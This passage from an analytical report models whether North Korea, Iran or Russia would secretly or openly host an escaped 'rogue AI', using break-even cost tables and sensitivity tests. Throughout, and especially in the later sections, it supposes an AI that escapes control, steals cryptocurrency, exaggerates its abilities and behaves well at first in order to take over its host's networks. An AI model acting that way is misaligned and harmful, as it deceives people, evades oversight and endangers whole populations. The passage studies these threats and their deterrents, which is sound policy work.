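The best guide to M is the effect of the present war. Before it began, the IMF expected Iran's economy to grow by 1.1% this year, according to WKZO, an American radio station. In October it expected a fall of 7.6%, 8.7 points worse. The central M adds about 20 points for rebuilding and slower growth in later years. Some of the 8.7 points are due to the blockade rather than bombing. Output was down 10.1% between late March and late June, according to Khaberni's *الناتج الإجمالي المحلي في إيران يتراجع بأكثر من 10% خلال الحرب* (2026). The IMF's *April 2026 Regional Economic Outlook Update* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 7 April, so most of that quarter came after the heaviest fighting.

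**Russia.** Russia's budget is expected to receive 7.584 trillion roubles from oil and gas in 2026 and 33.598 trillion from other sources, according to Prime's *Нефтегазовые доходы фелерального бюджета оцениваются в 7,584 трлн рублей* (2026). The original plan was for 8.918 trillion and 31.365 trillion respectively, according to the Gaidar Institute (2026). So compared with its plans, Russia has already lost oil and gas income worth 0.6% of national income, and has more than made up for it with other revenue.

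The central estimate of T is only 0.4%. Half of it reflects the one-in-five chance that India stops buying Russian oil, and the rest allows for slower and more expensive Chinese supplies. R rests mainly on the frozen reserves, worth about 9% of a year's income, plus 3% for a year of easier trade. Exposure lowers the chance of getting these back by 10 percentage points. The 0.4% for m again comes from the estimate for open attacks. M is little better than a placeholder, because an American strike on Russia might hit only one building or lead to nuclear war, which would do far more damage than the highest value in the table.

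### What the AI would have to offer

Hosting pays when its benefit, V, exceeds the expected cost. For Iran, the total loss after exposure is

0.2 + 1.5 + 3.3 + (0.16 × 30) = 9.8% of a year's income

A secret host might face a 20% chance of exposure within a year, so the AI would have to offer more than

1 + (0.2 × 9.8) = 2.96%, or about $9 billion

For an open host, p is not quite 1, since other states might doubt the announcement. At 90% the AI would have to offer more than

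1 + (0.9 × 9.8) = 9.82%, or about $29 billion

The same calculation for all three countries gives these break-even benefits for one year of hosting:

| | Secret, p = 0.2 (low / central / high) | Open, p = 0.9 (low / central / high) | Central values in dollars (secret, open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 0.2% / 1.2% / 16% | 0.4% / 3.7% / 37% | $0.4 billion, $1.3 billion |
| Iran | 0.3% / 3.0% / 22% | 0.9% / 9.8% / 65% | $9 billion, $29 billion |
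| Russia | 0.2% / 1.3% / 11% | 0.4% / 2.6% / 16% | $37 billion, $71 billion |

The low and high results assume that every term is at its lowest or highest at once, which is unlikely.

North Korea's threshold is small compared with what its hackers already steal. The $3.6 billion that platforms did not freeze after the Binance theft equals almost 11% of its national income, before launderers take their share. V includes only what an AI adds to what human hackers can do, but $400 million a year is a modest addition. Iran would need more than two hauls the size of the Binance one each year. Russia's threshold for secret hosting equals two fifths of its 2026 budget deficit, and no plausible amount of theft would reach it.

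Russia's budget for 2027 to 2029 includes record spending on defence and security and new tax rises to pay for the war, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Approves 2027-29 Budget With Record Military Spending* (2026). A government making those sacrifices could easily decide that an AI that improved its drones or intelligence gathering was worth $37 billion.

A 20% yearly chance of exposure becomes a 67% chance over five years. The host would also benefit in each of those years, so a longer arrangement is not necessarily worse for it. But a government that plans on hosting undetected for one year may end up exposed.

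### The ruler's own risk

The central values of l follow from the earlier comparison of leaders. Kim Jong Un's nuclear weapons limit his added risk to about 1 point. The added risk for Iran's leader is 5 points because he resembles the earlier case of a hunted man who expects no truce. Vladimir Putin's is half a point, partly because Ukraine already has ample reason to target him.

Suppose a ruler would give up w per cent of national income to avoid one extra percentage point of risk to his life or power. The break-even benefits for secret hosting become

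- North Korea: 1.2 + 0.2w
- Iran: 3.0 + w
- Russia: 1.3 + 0.1w

At w = 5, Iran's threshold rises from 3% to 8%, or $24 billion, while North Korea's reaches only 2.2% and Russia's 1.8%. Nobody knows the right value of w for any of these leaders, but changing it affects Iran's threshold about five times as much as North Korea's. A threat to the leader personally is therefore a serious deterrent mainly in Iran.

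### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one term and keeps the others at their central values. Each cell gives the break-even benefit for secret hosting, then for open hosting. Some events that are only possible in the first table are certain in these tests.

| Assumption | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 1.2 / 3.7 | 3.0 / 9.8 | 1.3 / 2.6 |
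| Nobody cuts trade | 0.8 / 2.0 | 2.7 / 8.5 | 1.3 / 2.2 |
| China cuts trade | 1.7 / 6.1 | 3.9 / 14.0 | 1.9 / 5.3 |
| China also stops crude oil | 5.7 / 24.1 | does not apply | does not apply |
| No strikes under way | 1.2 / 3.7 | 2.5 / 7.9 | 1.3 / 2.6 |
| Full war already under way | 1.0 / 2.8 | 2.2 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 2.5 |
| Relief not believed | 1.1 / 3.2 | 2.3 / 6.9 | 1.1 / 1.5 |
| Relief believed | 1.8 / 6.4 | 3.6 / 12.8 | 2.5 / 8.0 |

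In the third row, China halves its trade with North Korea and Russia, and Iran's imports fall by a quarter because its neighbours follow China's lead. Iran's m falls to 9% if no strikes are under way and to 4% in a full war, as in the earlier example of a country already being bombed. "Relief believed" means that exposure would lower the chance of relief by 60 percentage points.

Whether any of this changes a government's decision depends on V. If an AI offered each host 3% of its national income, that would be about $1 billion for North Korea, $9 billion for Iran and $82 billion for Russia.

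North Korea gains more than it loses by secretly hosting a rogue AI in every row of the table except the one in which China stops the crude oil. Halving the rest of the trade would not outweigh the gain. China's leverage over this decision therefore depends on closing a pipeline that it has never kept shut for more than a few days.

Iran is almost exactly at break-even, so each of the three assumptions can tip the decision. Belief in relief has the largest effect, with a swing of 1.3 points for secret hosting. According to Geo News' *IMF sees 1.3% contraction in Pakistan, Middle East and North Africa* (2026), the IMF expected the conflict to abate in early 2027 and Iran's economy then to grow by 3.6%. If Tehran shares that expectation, it has a recovery to protect. But Iran's central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, said in October that reserves could comfortably pay for food, medicine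 and raw materials until the end of President Trump's term. Al-Eqtisadiah adds that he would not disclose their size. He had an obvious reason to sound confident, but if he meant it, Iran is prepared to wait for another president, and the threat of losing relief from Trump is weaker.

At that price, Russia gains from secret hosting in every row. It also gains slightly from open hosting, unless China cuts its trade or Moscow believes that sanctions relief is within reach. The prospect of relief changes the result so much only because the frozen reserves are so large, and Russian officials have little reason to expect them back soon. A Chinese trade cut would hurt Russia more than the budget figures show, because Russia could not quickly buy replacements for Chinese machine tools.

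Strikes matter most for Iran, and they make it more willing to host a rogue AI. A full war would lower Iran's price by about a quarter for secret hosting and a third for open hosting. It would also lower North Korea's price for open hosting from 3.7% to 2.8%, just below the 3% on offer.

### What each country could offer an AI

The AI also has to decide whether to go to one of these countries. None of the three has much compute by American standards, although smuggling makes the true totals uncertain.

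Russia has the most AI chips of these countries. Before the 2022 sanctions, the technology company Yandex built three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2024 an Indian drug company reportedly shipped Russia 1,111 high-end Dell servers, which could hold almost 9,000 more chips at eight per server. By comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI was running about 200,000 newer and faster chips in Memphis alone by 2025.

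Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, was about as fast on the standard test when it opened in 2021 as 40 of Yandex's chips. Iran lost some of its other machines in the bombing of Sharif University, and power cuts interrupt the rest. North Korea has no publicly known large AI cluster. Its stolen money could in principle pay for one, since $3.6 billion would buy around 90,000 chips at $40,000 each, including their servers, but getting that many across the border unnoticed would be harder than paying for them. The chips would need about 126 megawatts, which is 4% of the country's average electricity output by South Korean estimates.

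The AI would need far less computing power just to survive. A model that fills one terabyte fits on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so even North Korea could keep a few copies running. Yandex's largest machine, with 1,592 chips, could run about 100. Each copy can work on several tasks at once, which is enough for a large hacking operation, but the AI might rent or steal much more computing power elsewhere.

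These limits also affect V. Stealing cryptocurrency needs few chips, so North Korea, which has the least hardware, could still get the modest benefit that would make hosting worthwhile. For Russia to benefit enough, the AI would have to do research or military work worth tens of billions of dollars, which would probably take many more copies than Russia's known machines can run. An AI with better options would have little reason to approach any of these governments until other countries had started to shut it out.

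### What the rule leaves out

Leaders act on their own estimate of the odds, which may differ from the true odds used in the rule. If Iran's leaders put the chance of exposure at 5% when it is really 50%, they will host for anything above 1.5% of national income, although the true threshold is 5.9%. Mullah Omar similarly underestimated the chance of American retaliation before September 2001. Leaders can also overestimate the chance of exposure, especially in Tehran, where Israeli agents have already found so many commanders.

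The AI would have a strong incentive to encourage the first kind of mistake. It could exaggerate what it can do, or assure its hosts that nobody will find it. A sensible government would discount these promises. If Iranian officials gave the AI a one-in-four chance of delivering, it would have to promise $36 billion for them to value the offer at $9 billion. But the AI could promise more without giving anything up, and a few early successes might persuade officials to believe the rest. The AI could hide H even more easily than the true V, because a system that meant to take over its host's networks would behave well at first.

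The AI might also protect the ruler. Secret hosting adds p × l to the ruler's danger from abroad, which is 0.2 percentage points for Kim, 1 point for Iran's leader and 0.1 for Putin. Autocrats have roughly a 3% chance of violent or irregular removal in their first year. An AI that prevented one in ten such removals would lower that risk by 0.3 points, more than secret hosting adds for Kim or Putin. Both have ruled for a long time and probably face less danger than a new autocrat, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, very little protection would make secret hosting look safer to them than refusing. For Iran's leader, the AI would have to prevent about a third of such removals to offset the added danger.

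Protection against bombing matters more to a state that hosts the AI openly, because a hidden AI cannot threaten anyone. If Iran could halve m by threatening retaliation, the benefit it would need to break even on open hosting would fall from 9.8% to 7.7%.

Multiplying m by M also ignores the correlation between them. An AI that had killed hundreds of people abroad would make strikes both more likely and heavier, so the expected loss is probably higher than the product of the two central values. If we use the 58% estimate for an attack in that case, and still allow for a campaign that might happen anyway, Iran's threshold for secret hosting rises to 4.3%, even if the strikes are no heavier.

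### Whether the numbers mean anything

The best objection to a table of invented numbers is that readers may mistake them for knowledge. Kempkey and colleagues expressed the risks of great-power war and terrorism as terms multiplied together, much as the rule for hosting does. They refused to do this for loss of control over AI because they considered the causes too speculative for even rough values "without producing false precision". They judged other probabilities using the British intelligence service's yardstick, which ties phrases such as "highly unlikely" to ranges of percentages, and warned that their judgements were about the direction of a change and not its size.

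Their caution applies fully here, because North Korea's highest threshold for secret hosting is almost 100 times its lowest, and nobody could defend choosing 1.2% over 0.6% or 3%. Using words instead of numbers would hide this problem without solving it. On the British yardstick, a 10% and a 20% chance of exposure are both "highly unlikely", yet the second doubles the expected punishment. Writing the numbers down at least lets a critic replace them, and a conclusion should be judged by whether it holds when they change.

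We can't tell from the table whether Russia or North Korea has the lower threshold as a share of income, because the order depends on the column. We also can't tell from it how likely any of the three countries is to host a rogue AI, because that depends on an offer no one has seen.

Further condemnation would indeed matter little. Even the highest S, Iran's 1%, would raise the threshold for secret hosting by only 0.2 points. Iran also has the most to lose after exposure in the low, central and high columns, as long as the same degree of pessimism applies to all three countries. This counts against the view that the most heavily punished government has the least left to lose.

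The main deterrent also differs between Iran and Russia. Under secret hosting, Iran's expected punishment is larger than H, the harm a host risks from the AI itself, in every column, while Russia's is smaller. Raising the penalties for hosting is therefore more likely to influence Iran, and evidence that a rogue AI would turn on its host is more likely to influence Russia.
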